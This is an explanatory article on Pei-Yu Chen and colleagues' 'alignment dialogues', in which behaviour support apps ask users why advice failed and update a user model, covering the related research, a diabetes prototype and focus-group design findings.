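# AI Alignment Dialogues: support agents that ask users what they need

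## What alignment dialogues are and why they were proposed

An alignment dialogue is a conversation between a user and support software, such as an exercise or diet app, to find out why the software's advice does not fit the user and correct it. The idea comes from Pei-Yu Chen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and four colleagues. In the doctoral dissertation *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen (2026) illustrates it with an invented user, Sarah, who has a demanding job and wants to get fitter. Her app suggests a run while she is in an important meeting and, on another day, a workout in pouring rain. When she skips a suggested run one afternoon, the app asks why. Sarah answers that she was too stressed after work and preferred something lighter. The app stores that answer and uses it when it next picks an activity.

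Chen calls such an app a behaviour support agent, meaning software that helps a person do what they have set out to do. Skipping the run is non-adherence, or failing to do what one had set as a goal. The agent chooses its advice using a user model, a stored description of the person's goals, habits, circumstances and, in Chen's design, values. A value is what someone considers important in life, such as health, comfort or family. Psychologists have drawn up several lists of values and find that an adult's values stay fairly stable, which makes them worth storing. Sarah's stress may be gone tomorrow, but if she puts evenings with her family ahead of fitness, she probably still will in six months, and an agent that has stored this can get many later suggestions right.

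Sarah also has her own understanding of her goals, needs and values, called her self-model, which the agent cannot access directly. Misalignment occurs when the agent's support does not match what she needs or wants. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment dialogue as one in which agent and user "try to achieve or maintain alignment". This includes conversations that only establish whether anything is wrong, since a skipped run might mean that the agent made a bad suggestion or just that Sarah had a bad day.

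The idea draws partly on research on teams, which tend to perform better when their members understand the task and each other in similar ways. Chen extends this to a person and an agent, but notes that many researchers on behaviour change prefer the concept of a working alliance, which consists of shared goals, agreement on tasks and a personal bond. A good working alliance strongly predicts whether people follow treatment advice.

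The proposal first appeared as a one-page conference abstract, Chen (2022), *AI Alignment Dialogues*, at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The full paper followed in January 2023 and was revised that October. Chen wrote it with Myrthe Tielman and Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft and Dirk Heylen and Birna van Riemsdijk of the University of Twente. A second 2023 paper, for a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, used the same group discussions with potential users. A journal article reporting an experiment came out in 2025. On 9 March 2026, Chen defended the dissertation that collects this work.

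### The case against relying on behavioural data

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in ways that benefit people. In much of the technical work on it, the system learns what people value from their behavior. A standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function (a scoring of situations and actions) that would explain them. Chen and colleagues think this approach suits support agents poorly, for reasons that vary a good deal in strength.

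The reason most specific to behaviour support is that data record what a person has done, while people install an exercise app because they want to do something else. If Sarah's log for the past year shows few runs, an agent that inferred her wishes from the log would suggest few runs. Similarly, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues, against the economists' idea of revealed preference, that someone who misses a goal within reach did not necessarily want to miss it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues more generally that people care about far more than they can ever show by acting, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. He proposes inferring some values from other values as well as from behaviour. So the argument rules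 out treating past behaviour as a direct guide to what a person wants, but it does not show that the agent has to ask. Asking and inference could also work together, since a value that Sarah states is the kind of input such inference needs.

People also act against their own values, and this makes inference from behaviour shaky even in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann put the difficulty in mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function *R* (what the person wants) and a planner *p* (how the person turns wants into actions, biases included). Together these produce the policy *π*, the full pattern of what the person does in each situation:

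*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only *π*. For any *R*, some planner would produce the observed *π*, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants. Sarah's skipped runs are consistent with wanting to be fit but being poor at following through, wanting to rest and doing so with perfect efficiency, or hating rest and reliably choosing the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what that person wants. Reversing the sign of the reward and pairing it with a planner that reverses it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The explanation that people want exactly what they do is among the simplest, whereas a realistic one has to list many particular biases.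 An agent that acts without further assumptions also runs a large risk, because whatever it does, some reward function it cannot rule out makes its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible. The paper concludes that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

This supports the case for dialogue less than it seems to. Sarah's statement that she was stressed is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own reasons. That assumption is usually sensible, and asking is one way to get the outside information that the mathematics shows is needed. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on people's own reports, because people judge their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. They also accept that current inference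 methods do well on many well-specified problems.

Chen and colleagues also cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin on irrational behaviour. Butlin's 2021 conference poster, *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, raises the further difficulty that people value things in several ways at once. What they choose, what they judge to be good, what gives them pleasure and what their brains' learning systems treat as rewarding can all differ, so a machine meant to learn "what people value" needs to know which of these to learn. Conversation mostly reveals what people judge to be good. Those judgements are probably the right place for a support agent to start, since people use them to set goals and then fail to choose accordingly.

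A robot can also infer what a person wants while that person is teaching it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot starts from a range of possibilities. Both gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach even though the rules don't require it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) scales the method up and relaxes its assumption that the human is rational. In the paper's solutions, the human acts in ways that teach, and the robot achieves more for the human by interpreting those actions as lessons.

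Here the human teaches the robot through moves in a task. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) describes the original set-up as one where human and robot take turns demonstrating and performing. A spoken question could also be a move in such a game, which would blur the contrast between inferring and asking. But the game requires a human who already knows the reward in full, whereas Sarah may only discover what matters to her when a question makes her think about it. Chen and colleagues rely on a milder version of the same assumption when they treat users as the "ultimate source" on their own needs.

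Chen grants in the dissertation that people who answer direct questions about their values can give "incomplete or hypothetical" responses that do not match what they do in real life. The proposed improvement is to ask about a concrete occasion, such as this afternoon's run, instead of giving users a questionnaire with a fixed list of values. That should make answers less hypothetical. It helps less with incompleteness, because a tired user will give the first reason that comes to mind, and the focus groups showed that users tend to dislike questions about values. Answering questions also takes effort, while being tracked reduces users' privacy. Chen and colleagues conjecture that designers must trade privacy, effort and correctness against one another, because an agent that neither tracks nor asks is unlikely to give the right support. They leave open whether users see the choice that way.

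Another complaint is that users find it hard to inspect what a system has learned from data, and so hard to trust or correct it. Chen wants a user model made of explicit entries that the user can understand, challenge and change. This is a good reason to build such a model but a weaker reason to fill it through conversation, because a designer could also fill a readable model from step counts, or feed a chat into an unreadable one. Chen began the project before large language models came into wide use, and grants that these models, the obvious choice for running such a conversation today, are opaque and can contradict themselves. A conversation does give Sarah some idea of what the app has recorded about her, because she supplied the information.

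### Manipulation, by data or by conversation

The last reason concerns manipulation. In *Optimization of what?*, Sax (2021) argues that makers of commercial health apps promise to improve users' health but mainly optimise engagement, because every common business model for apps rewards having many active users. One of Sax's examples is the meditation app Headspace, which advertised for an analyst to "drive growth and engagement". Sax notes that job adverts suggest this practice but do not prove it.

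Sax defines manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing another person's decisions to serve the manipulator's own ends by exploiting one of that person's traits. The manipulator considers the other person's interests only as far as they are useful. Hidden personalisation easily fits this definition, and so does a friendly chat. Knowing more about someone makes it easier to find a trait to exploit, and Sax notes that the influence can succeed even when the target notices it. If Sarah tells an agent when she is stressed and what she feels guilty about, it has more useful information for manipulating her than any step counter could provide. Sax concludes more broadly that the conditions for empowering users and for manipulating them largely overlap, so whose ends the agent serves matters more than whether it watches users or asks them questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that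 others can exploit users' emotions and state that alignment dialogues do not aim to manipulate them, but this statement of intent offers no safeguard.

The ethical reflection in Chen's dissertation discusses two related problems. The first is that a user may want harmful support, such as help exercising to a dangerous degree or skipping medication against medical advice. Chen compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. The agent could refuse, gently redirect the user or bring in a human expert, but each option requires someone to decide beforehand where the limits lie. The second problem is pressure in the name of health. Ideas of what is healthy carry moral judgements, for instance about body weight, and a user may reject a weight-loss goal because they find such goals psychologically harmful. An agent that keeps insisting can then feel coercive. Chen wants the agent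 to treat such resistance as a possible difference in values, and sometimes to help users defend their own position. The reflection does not discuss Sax's case of a company using the conversation itself for its own ends.

### What the agent should align with

Chen and colleagues limit their proposal to the personal values of one user. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, criticise alignment research in general for focusing on a single operator, because this leaves out how people who disagree should settle on common principles. The limit is reasonable for an app that schedules workouts, but it is a problem in cases like the skipped medication, where an agent that considers only the user's wishes has no grounds to refuse.

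Even with one user, "alignment" can mean several things. Chen and colleagues work with five possible targets, drawn from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. The original list, by Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, has six, because it separates the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals from the preferences the person would have if well informed. Applied to Sarah, the five pull apart quickly:

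- **Instructions:** the agent does what she told it to do. She asked for a run on Mondays, so it suggests a run on Monday, storm or no storm.
- **Intentions:** the agent does what she meant. She presumably did not mean during meetings.
- **Preferences:** the agent does what her behaviour shows she prefers. After enough dismissed runs it stops suggesting them.
- **Interests:** the agent does what is objectively good for her, which may mean pressing her to exercise whatever she says.
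- **Values:** the agent does what is right by the moral standards that she or her society holds.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's six targets and reports a growing consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. These preferences can be harmful or misinformed, and people adapt them to what they think they can get. Gabriel favours values as the target, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises his definition as too vague to put into practice. Chen and colleagues use "values" more modestly to mean whatever the individual finds important, including comfort.

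The list exposes a conflict that every support agent faces. Sarah wants to stay in tonight, but her own longer-term goal requires her to exercise. Chen and colleagues call this a moral challenge and decline to settle it. They ask how users want to talk about what they want or need, and hope that the conversation itself will help the agent find the most appropriate support. That is a fair way to limit a study, but it is harder to stay neutral when designing an agent. They later lean towards long-term goals themselves, writing that such an agent must support users towards their goals even when users do not want this at the moment. They also let the agent try to persuade a reluctant user. Anyone who builds the agent has to decide how long it should keep trying, which already means weighing present wants against long-term needs.

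### How new the idea was

An alignment dialogue is a conversation meant to bring an agent's support into line with what the user needs. Linguists use the similar phrase "dialogue alignment" for something different, the way speakers converge as they talk, for example by settling on the same word for an object. Converging on words may also help an alignment dialogue achieve its purpose.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues presented their work as the first proposal to approach AI alignment through dialogue. Taken broadly, that claim is wrong, because *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had appeared in *Science Robotics* in July 2022, six months before the full paper. It describes a system in which a robot infers what its human teammates want from their instructions and feedback, and explains its own decisions to them. The values it infers are the relative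 importance of the team's several goals. Chen and colleagues also mention chatbots that uncover people's values by "laddering", an interview technique that moves from concrete choices to the reasons behind them, and support agents that ask about a user's goals and beliefs to tailor their explanations. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Chen and colleagues were the first to use the conversation itself to repair a mismatch between one person and a support agent already in use. They then studied how people want that conversation to go.

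## How a dialogue finds and repairs a mismatch

### What has to match

Sarah's exercise app may make suggestions that don't suit what she needs or wants, its user model may differ from her self-model, and she may not do what she intends to do. Chen and colleagues count all three as misalignment, but they aim their dialogues at the first, the mismatch in support. They use "need" to mean anything, such as a reminder to exercise, that helps the user reach a goal the agent promotes.

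According to Chen's dissertation, the dialogue is meant to improve the agent's support by making its user model more accurate, because the agent reasons from that model to choose its suggestions. A gap between Sarah's behaviour and her intentions is only a warning sign, because a skipped run may mean that the suggestion was bad, that her goals have changed, or neither.

Chen and colleagues also describe the mismatch in support as the broadest kind, including the other two. Taken literally, that is too strong, because an agent with a wrong user model can still give good advice by luck, and Sarah can miss her goal despite good advice. The claim works better as a statement of priorities, meaning that errors in the model and missed workouts matter because they may call for different support.

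### Why support stops fitting

Some mismatches exist from the start. The agent may reason badly from accurate information, or its first picture of the user may be wrong. In other cases the picture was right and then something changed. Chen and colleagues list three such changes:

- **Context:** the user's surroundings change, as when it rains or a friend has a birthday.
- **Internal state:** the user is tired, stressed or ill.
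- **Desired behaviour:** the user wants something different from before.

Chen and colleagues keep stress separate from context because they limit context to objective facts outside the user. This matters in practice because an app can look up the weather but will usually have to ask about stress.

The right repair depends on the cause. If it is raining, the agent should suggest a different activity for today. If Sarah's goal has changed, the agent should update its user model, or it will make the same unwanted suggestion every week. If the agent's reasoning is faulty, more facts about Sarah will not help, because it already has the right ones. The dialogues that Chen and colleagues describe can produce a new plan or a changed user model, but they include no step for repairing the agent's reasoning.

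### John's schedule, phase by phase

Before any alignment dialogue, the agent and the user first discuss the user's goals and values. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a user called John tells the agent his preferred exercise schedule and asks for reminders. In the dissertation's fuller version, he runs on Mondays, cycles on Thursdays and does home fitness on Saturdays. After a while he no longer likes this routine.

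Either the user or the agent can start the dialogue. The agent can do so when the user skips a planned activity or does something unexpected, or at a regular check-in. Here John starts it by complaining about the schedule, so the agent doesn't need to detect the mismatch.

The support conversation comes next and deals with the advice at hand. The agent may move or cancel a workout, or try to persuade the user to do it. John's agent first asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise. This question is useful because a yes would put the goal itself in doubt. John says he is still motivated and just wants more variety, so the goal can stay. The agent asks what he would like to include, and he requests swimming and a more random order.

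Many dialogues can stop at this phase. The user may agree to do the workout, or the agent may judge that more persuasion would only annoy the user. Otherwise, the agent can move on to a user model conversation and ask about the reasons behind a request, including the user's values. It does this to find the root cause and learn something that applies to other situations. The user model conversation ends when the agent changes the user model or drops the subject.

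In John's case the two conversations merge. The agent never asks why he wants variety, but his request covers all future weeks, so granting it means changing the user model. Chen and colleagues do not treat the phases as strictly separate. The agent agrees to the changes and asks whether John wants anything else. He says no, and the dialogue ends.

Chen and colleagues do not spell out what the agent would store. The entries below are an invented illustration, using the days from the fuller version:

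| Entry in John's user model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exercise more | Exercise more |
| Activities to suggest | Running, cycling, home fitness | Running, cycling, home fitness, swimming |
| Timing | A fixed activity for each day | Same three days, activity chosen at random |
| Reason for the change | None | Wants variety; deeper reason unknown |

The last row shows what a further question might add. If John answered that any routine bores him, the agent could also vary his meal suggestions before he complained about them. If he answered that running had begun to hurt his knees, the agent should drop running rather than randomize the order. Chen and colleagues leave open when the agent should ask such questions, though Chen's later experiment suggests which topics lead up to them.

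### How the agent stores what it learns

For one answer to improve many later suggestions, the user model needs more structure than a list of likes and dislikes. Three of the researchers behind alignment dialogues, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, had already worked on this. *What should I do?* (2018) links a person's actions to the values each action promotes or demotes, and lets the context change those links.

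The actions form a hierarchy with two kinds of connection. One action can be a way of doing another, as taking the bus is a way of going to work, or part of another, as buying a ticket is part of taking the bus.

In an illustrative model of Sarah, running and cycling are ways of exercising outdoors, which is a way of exercising, and exercising promotes her health. When it rains, exercising outdoors also demotes her comfort. If she turns down a run because she hates getting wet, the agent can attach that reason to outdoor exercise in general, so it won't suggest a bike ride next. It can instead look for something that promotes health without demoting comfort, such as a workout at home.

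Such a model also lets the agent give its reasons in words Sarah uses. But the agent cannot tell from her answer where in the hierarchy the new fact belongs. She may mind the rain when walking but not when cycling, in which case the agent has generalised too far and will have to ask again.

### What goes wrong when an agent builds the model by talking

Filling in a model like this through conversation is hard. Berka, Balata and colleagues tried it in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (2022) with visually impaired people, who could travel more independently with a navigation aid. A conversational agent asked participants about their journeys, the values behind their choices and where they needed assistance. Seven people took part in a first study and eight in a second.

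By "misalignment" Berka and colleagues mean that user and agent misunderstand each other during the conversation, which is narrower than Chen's use of the word. They found four levels of it:

1. **The user misunderstands the structure of the model.** Some participants lost track of how values related to actions, or could not tell how specific an action should be.
2. **The user misunderstands the concepts.** "Value" caused the most trouble. Some people named a friend's presence as a value that swimming promotes, when they probably meant that a friend's presence makes swimming better.
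3. **The user does not know how to answer.** Some listed several things at once when the agent would accept only one, or did not realise that they could say no value applied.
4. **The agent misunderstands the user.** Speech recognition turned "on foot" into "on food".

Problems at the more abstract levels led to problems at the more concrete ones. For example, one participant did not understand that an action must either promote or demote a value, and so tried to answer "both". These problems eventually led to false entries in the user model. The agent read its interpretation back for confirmation, but some users confirmed mistakes because they did not notice them or could not be bothered to correct them. This is a problem for any design that relies on users to check their own models.

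Between the two studies, Berka and colleagues simplified the set-up. They replaced an abstract term for ways of doing something with "routes", limited the depth of the hierarchy, added a tutorial and offered a fixed list of seven values, such as safety, comfort and independence. The agent's average score on a standard usability scale rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, or from unacceptable to marginally acceptable. It rose even though software had replaced the experimenter who typed in participants' words in the first study. With so few participants and so many simultaneous changes, nobody can tell which change helped most.

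The mishearings deserve less weight today, because the participants were native Czech speakers talking to an English speech recogniser and the technology has improved since. Berka and colleagues expect confusion about structure and concepts to persist with other kinds of agent, since it comes from the sort of model the agent is trying to fill. Their remedy was to simplify the model, but a simpler model can express less. A traveller whose value is not among the seven listed has to pick the nearest one or none.

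### The prototype

*Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change*, a 2024 conference paper by Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues, presents a prototype of the full process, which the dissertation describes at greater length. The prototype supports people with type 2 diabetes, for whom diet and exercise are a main part of treatment.

The agent starts with a scripted dialogue, in which fixed rules determine what it asks. A second component turns each answer into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. When a patient called Pedro says that he loves walking, the prototype records *Pedro – like – walking*. It can combine these statements into larger ones to capture more complicated answers.

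The statements go into a user knowledge graph, a network of facts about Pedro. The graph also holds his blood sugar and weight, his values, practical details such as appointments, and his doctor's recommendations. A separate medical knowledge graph holds general facts about diabetes and which treatments suit which patients.

The last component, the reasoner, uses both graphs in two steps. It first compares Pedro's health data with the medical knowledge to decide what type of intervention he needs, such as more physical activity. Then it uses his preferences, values and circumstances to choose a specific action of that type. If he likes company and dislikes gyms, it can suggest a walk with friends.

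The order of these steps amounts to an answer to a question that Chen and colleagues declined to settle in 2023, whether an agent should follow what users want or what they need. The prototype chooses the type of support based on medical need, then adapts its form to what the patient wants. This seems a sensible default for diabetes care, but it would work much less well for a patient who rejects the medical goal itself. Chen says in an ethical reflection that the agent should take such patients seriously.

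Conference visitors could talk to the prototype and watch the graphs change. Chen reports no evaluation with users and leaves testing, including trials with users simulated by large language models, to future work. The prototype therefore shows that the components can work together, but not how often the extracted statements are correct or whether patients would get better advice.

### Letting the user correct the reasoning

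In the dialogues described so far, the user does most of the explaining. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) has the agent explain its reasoning too, so that the user can find the faulty step. This addresses a case that Chen's design does not handle, in which the agent has the right facts but still reaches the wrong conclusion.

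The agent uses default logic, a formal way of reasoning with assumptions that usually hold but have exceptions. It starts with a knowledge base *K* of facts it treats as certain and a set *D* of default rules. Under each rule, the agent assumes *ψ* if *φ* is true and nothing contradicts *ψ*. One rule might suggest a run if it is not raining, and another might suggest the rowing machine unless something rules it out. If *K* includes the fact that the user wants only one workout a day, the agent cannot accept both suggestions. It then works out each consistent set of conclusions and picks the one that ranks highest, often by the user's preferences.

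A realignment dialogue begins when the user rejects a recommendation, and runs as follows:

1. The agent states the goal, the action and the relevant context behind its advice.
2. The user picks out the part that is wrong.
3. If that part follows from *K*, the agent shows a minimal set of entries that imply it, and the user removes whatever is false.
4. If it was only an assumption, the agent asks what it should have assumed instead, and then looks for the reason it did not.

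That last search can end in several ways. If the agent considered the user's alternative but ranked it too low, the user changes the ranking. If the agent has no rule that leads to the alternative, the user supplies one. If it has such a rule but something blocks it, the agent shows the user what is blocking it.

Wolff and colleagues show why dialogue is useful here with the example of a user who does not want to run "because it is raining." The agent may have failed to notice the rain. But the user may also mean that the agent should avoid runs in the rain where possible, or that it should never consider them. Each meaning requires a different correction. An agent that only stored "dislikes running in rain" would get the first case wrong, because it may already have known about that preference.

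The explanations are faithful to the agent's reasoning because the agent derives them from the formal proof of its conclusion. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue in practice, so it is unclear whether people can use the explanations. The dialogue asks users to deal with facts, assumptions and rankings, and Berka's participants struggled with something simpler. A user could also delete something that the agent needs to give safe advice. Wolff and colleagues want to protect some entries from change but have not worked out how.

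### Mismatches that the dialogue misses or creates

An agent that starts a dialogue only after skipped workouts will overlook people who keep exercising but are unhappy with it. John could have kept running every Monday for months while disliking it, and his record would have shown no missed workouts. Regular check-ins would catch some of these cases, but the agent would have to ask more questions.

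A mismatch is even harder to spot when the agent's support is right by accident. In another of Chen's scenarios, the agent advises John to cycle to work for his health. He does cycle, but only because it is better for the environment than driving. Everything the agent observes fits its mistaken belief that he cycles for his health. The mistake shows only when a new bus stop opens in front of his house and he starts taking the bus, which is green and convenient. If the agent then used health arguments to persuade him to cycle again, it would be appealing to a motive he never had.

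Asking does not guarantee a usable answer either. In one version of the dialogue in Chen's later experiment, about 15 per cent of responses explained why people had set their goal instead of why they had missed it. Software could extract every word of such a response correctly and still record it as the reason for a skipped workout.

Finally, the agent has to decide how long an answer should apply. John says one evening that he is too tired to exercise after a busy day at the office. In Chen's script, the agent can ask whether this is a one-off or whether it should stop suggesting exercise whenever he is tired. If it wrongly stores a general rule, and John is tired after most working days, it will rarely suggest exercise again. It will then have adapted to his behaviour instead of his goal, which is the fault that Chen and colleagues find in learning from behaviour. If it stores nothing,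 it will have to ask again the next time he is tired. Wolff and colleagues also leave the difference between temporary exceptions and permanent changes to future work. One cautious option would be to store the answer provisionally and check it with John when he is rested.

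## The focus groups and the design advice drawn from them

To find out how people would want an alignment dialogue to go, Chen and colleagues showed written examples to potential users and asked for their opinions. Thirteen adults, eight men and five women, took part in two online focus groups of seven and six people. They came from various countries and their average age was 26. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and social media.

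### What the participants read

The researchers chose group discussions over single interviews so that participants could react to each other's views. Each session lasted about an hour and a half. After some general talk about support agents, participants read dialogues between an agent and the fictional John, and imagined that they were him. They discussed six scenarios:

- **Rain:** John does not want to go running because it is wet outside.
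- **Mood:** he is too tired to exercise after a busy day at the office.
- **Birthday:** he wants pizza, cake and beer at his party.
- **Changed activities:** he finds his fixed exercise schedule too rigid.
- **Right by accident:** he cycles to work as the agent advises, but for the sake of the environment and not his health.
- **Pushy agent:** he refuses to go to the gym and the agent keeps insisting.

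The dialogues, which Chen reprints in the dissertation, describe John as a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure whose doctor wants him to exercise and eat less salt and oil. Participants in their twenties therefore had to imagine being about thirty years older, with a medical reason to follow the advice. They may have judged the agent's persistence differently from someone actually in John's position.

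Some scenarios had two versions of the dialogue, which differed in how deeply the agent asked about John's reasons, how it reacted to his non-adherence, and who started the conversation and when. For example, in one rain dialogue the agent learns only that John avoids outdoor exercise when it rains, while in the other it keeps asking why until he mentions comfort.

Participants said which version they preferred and why. The researchers also asked which agent seemed more intelligent, which seemed more supportive, and which would end up more "on the same page" with the user. They adapted these questions from a scale that measures how much people see a machine as a teammate.

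The versions being compared often differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference people were reacting to. In one birthday dialogue, John brings up the party and the agent accepts his plans, adding that it knows enjoyment matters to him. In the other, the agent brings up the party, calls the food unhealthy and puts him on a bland diet to make up for it.

### One study, two analyses

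*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a 2023 conference paper by Chen, Tielman and colleagues, uses data from the same 13 people as the full paper on alignment dialogues, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. For both papers, the researchers split the transcripts into small pieces and labelled each with a code, such as "guilt" or "user in control". They then grouped the codes into categories and looked for links between them.

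For the full paper, Chen and colleagues drew on grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data by constantly comparing its parts. This produced four categories: the content of the dialogue, its language, its impact on the user, and participants' wishes for extra functions. For the conference paper, they used thematic analysis, which looks for recurring themes, and made the user's characteristics a separate category. An independent researcher also coded the passages, and the two coders discussed their disagreements. The conference paper gives more detail on how participants reacted to each kind of dialogue, and the full paper lists the design advice. Chen and colleagues release the transcripts only on request, so outsiders need their permission to check the coding.

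### What participants liked and disliked

Most participants disliked dialogues where the agent probed for deeper reasons. They found the probing annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood its purpose. Participants also disliked it when the agent mentioned John's values, whether to acknowledge a value or to check that it had understood one. They said such remarks sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive and made them feel judged.

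When John did not want to exercise, participants preferred an agent that suggested an alternative over one that simply accepted his decision. One participant said of an agent that gave in, "it's not supporting him to be healthier". This suggests that when what users want now conflicts with what they need for their goals, they do not always want an agent to do as they say. But another participant would uninstall an app that carried on after being told to stop.

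Participants generally wanted the agent to start the conversation, as long as the user could also have a say. The best moment depended on the situation and on how serious the consequences would be. Participants found it weird when the agent asked whether a missed workout was a one-off, although the agent needs the answer to decide whether to change its user model.

Chen and colleagues did not count how many people preferred each version, and they warn against treating these reactions as proof that one version is better. A count would have meant little because there were only 13 people, and some may have gone along with the rest of their group.

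Participants read conversations rather than taking part in them. Chen notes that people tend to react more mildly to imagined situations than to real ones, so real users might feel more judged than the participants did. But some of the participants' discomfort may have come from seeing such questions for the first time, and it could fade as users get used to the agent.

### How wording and circumstances shape feelings

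Chen and colleagues used these reactions to build a model of how a dialogue affects its user. What the agent says can change how users feel about themselves, for instance by making them feel guilty, judged or punished. It can also change how they feel about the agent, which may seem rude, confusing or supportive. One effect can occur without the other. Users may delete an app if its agent seems rude, but they may keep using one that makes them feel guilty, and feel worse for it.

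The agent's wording affected how participants felt. When the agent compared John's comfort with his health, one participant said it "just gives me guilt". The phrase "unhealthy food" sounded like a judgement, and the bland diet felt like a punishment. Participants found the agent annoying when it reminded John that he had set the goal himself, but thought it would seem empathetic if it first acknowledged that he was tired.

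The same words can also affect people differently. The full paper names three reasons for this:

- **Understanding of the agent's purpose:** when the agent asked whether to record convenience as important to John, one participant said, "I don't get what the point of that question is for the app".
- **Expectations:** after John refused to run in the rain, the agent suggested cycling. This annoyed a participant who expected it to realise that he did not want to be outdoors.
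- **Circumstances:** a reminder that arrives when the user is busy is easy to forget, and the user may then decide that the agent is useless.

The conference paper adds personal preference to this list and replaces understanding of the agent's purpose with computer literacy. The replacement is hard to justify because the researchers never asked participants about their computer skills and inferred them from remarks in the discussion. It also blames users for confusion that a puzzling question would be enough to explain. Chen's dissertation argues more convincingly that when a dialogue fails to collect useful information, the design is more likely to be at fault than the user.

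The agent probably can't do its job without causing some unpleasant feelings, because it has to bring up missed workouts and support goals that conflict with what the user wants at that moment. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people in such a conflict have mixed feelings whichever option they choose, and other work arguing that technology needs some friction to make people stop, think and change. The realistic aim is therefore to avoid causing needless distress. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues later measured feelings such as guilt and shame in an experiment, reported in *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (2025).

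### Six pieces of advice

Chen and colleagues turned the findings into three suggestions and three considerations. They think the considerations need more research before designers can act on them in detail. The first three rows below are the suggestions.

| Advice for the agent | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Respond to non-adherence with empathy | Pointing out John's behaviour with a string of questions seemed rude |
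| Offer other ways to reach the goal | Participants liked moving a workout to another day or making it shorter |
| Give factual explanations with advice | One participant wanted to hear what a food does to blood sugar |
| Take care over wording and framing | "Unhealthy food" sounded like a judgement |
| Know when and how to start and stop, and leave the user in control | One participant would uninstall an agent that ignored a request to stop |
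| Adapt the style of support to the user | One participant wanted to choose between a tough trainer and an empathetic one |

Some of this advice is better supported than the rest. Part of the support for empathy, for example, comes from participants who wanted rewards for exercising, which is a wish for motivation rather than sympathy. The pieces of advice can also conflict. One participant wanted the agent to explain why a choice was bad, while another wanted it to say how to improve without pointing out mistakes. An agent could satisfy both by explaining the benefit of the better option.

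Other disagreements have no such compromise. One participant wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days. Another wanted it to move workouts, without asking, to days when John was not tired. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a personal style, but the agent then has to find out which style each user prefers. A simple setting would probably do this better than another conversation.

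The rain scenario shows how the advice could change a line of dialogue. John has just said that getting wet is uncomfortable, and the agent replies, "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" An invented alternative would be:

> Running in the rain can be miserable. A workout at home would help your blood pressure too. Would you like me to suggest indoor exercise when it rains?

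This reply shows some sympathy, offers an alternative with a factual reason, and leaves the decision to John. It also gets the agent the information it needs without asking him to defend his priorities. But the last question resembles the one about one-offs that participants found weird, so it might be better for the agent to ask it only after John has turned down a second run in the rain.

### Why questions about values went badly

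The dislike of questions about values is the most awkward finding for alignment dialogues, because a main purpose of these dialogues is to let users tell the agent their values directly. Chen and colleagues observed that the trouble started when the agent moved from the support conversation about today's workout to the user model conversation about deeper reasons.

They do not know why this happened but suggest several possible reasons. Values are abstract, and people are not used to discussing them with an app, so they may misunderstand the question. The conversation may also have become too personal too quickly, or the agent may have asked at the wrong time. Chen and colleagues add in the conference paper that a request for reasons can sound like a demand for justification. The chat format may make this worse because the agent can seem like a person with opinions about what the user does.

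The dialogues suggest a simpler explanation, that the questions were poor. In the rain scenario, John has already revealed that he values comfort when the agent asks him to rank it against his health. He rejects the comparison because indoor exercise would give him both. In the cycling scenario, he says he likes the bus because it is convenient, and the agent then asks whether convenience is important to him. Both questions add little to what John has just said, and the one about health also sounds like an accusation.

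Participants might have reacted better to a tactful question whose answer would clearly change the advice. For instance, a user's ranking of comfort and health would be useful on a day when no available activity offered both. The focus groups do not show whether this is true, because the dialogues did not compare good and bad ways of asking about the same value.

In the dissertation, Chen suggests some remedies. The agent could explain why it is asking and adapt its way of speaking to suit the user. It could also suggest reasons someone might resist an activity and accept those reasons without judgement, an approach Chen takes from work on health advice by Amal Abdulrahman and colleagues. For example, the agent might tell John that many people hate exercising in wet clothes and ask whether he feels the same.

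That would make it easier for John to answer and give him less reason to feel defensive. But he might agree with the suggested reason just to end the conversation, much as some of Berka and colleagues' participants confirmed mistakes.

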